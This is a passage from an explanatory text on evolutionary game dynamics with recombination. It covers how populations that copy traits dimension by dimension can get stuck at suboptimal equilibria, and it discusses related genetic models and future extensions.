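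The population may converge to a genotype that does not have the highest fitness. Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*, treat each locus as a player who chooses an allele, and every player's payoff is the fitness of the resulting genotype. With full recombination, the population converges to a pure Nash equilibrium of this game, a genotype that no change of a single allele can improve. In the example with old and new traits, both the old pair and the new pair are such equilibria. Without recombination, the population would converge to the genotype with the highest fitness.

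A new mutation adds an action to the game and can remove an equilibrium. For example, suppose a third design appears that earns 5.5 with the old marketing and 5.8 with the new. A firm with both old traits can then raise its payoff from 5 to 5.5 by adopting the third design, to 5.8 by adopting the new marketing, and to 6 by adopting the new design. Each step changes only one trait, so the old pair is no longer an equilibrium, and the new pair is the only one left.

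Nowak, Neidhart and colleagues (2014), in *Multidimensional Epistasis and the Transitory Advantage of Sex*, studied the same kind of trap in simulations of haploid populations. Most of their simulations had 16 loci with two alleles each. Each gene's effect on fitness depended on the other genes, so there were many genotypes that no single mutation could improve. Recombining populations often adapted faster for a while because they could combine helpful mutations from different individuals. Later they became stuck at such genotypes, and the populations without recombination always overtook them. In changing environments, the advantage of recombination could last indefinitely.

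Their explanation relies on earlier results for two loci. Above a critical recombination rate, which depends on the fitness values, the time a population takes to escape from a lower peak grows exponentially with population size. Without recombination, the time grows only as a power of population size. The threshold of 1/6 in Arigapudi and colleagues' first example has the same cause, since recombination breaks up the rare fitter pairs before they can spread. Their population is infinite, so above the threshold it never escapes the lower peak.

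Pontz and colleagues explain when allele shares alone describe the population well. If selection is much weaker than recombination, D quickly falls close to zero. From then on the allele shares nearly determine the state, and the population converges to an equilibrium. Stronger selection can lead to more complicated outcomes. In organisms with two copies of each gene, other researchers have found stable cycles even when every genotype's fitness is constant.

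In all these genetic models, fitness depends only on an individual's own genes, but in Arigapudi and colleagues' model, payoffs can also depend on what others do. That is why the second example can have a stable mixture of four strategies, while a haploid population with constant fitness ends up with a single genotype.

### Extensions

The 2023 version covers a broader class of rules. Under one of them, a revising agent copies a whole strategy with probability 1 − r, and otherwise picks one dimension at random and copies only the trait in that dimension. Higher-earning traits still grow at higher rates under this rule, so at a stationary state all traits in use in the same dimension earn the same.

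For future work, Arigapudi and colleagues suggest extending their model to several populations and deriving the recombinator equation from explicit rules for how individual agents revise their strategies. They also suggest applying the same separation into dimensions to the best response, logit and Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics.

Their model takes the division of strategies into dimensions as given, and they propose another model in which it depends on the payoffs. This division can determine the outcome. In the first example, if firms treat marketing and design as a single decision, there is only one dimension and the dynamic reduces to the replicator equation, so the strategy that earns 6 always takes over. If they treat them as two decisions and copy each from a different firm, the strategy that earns 5 can keep it from taking over.
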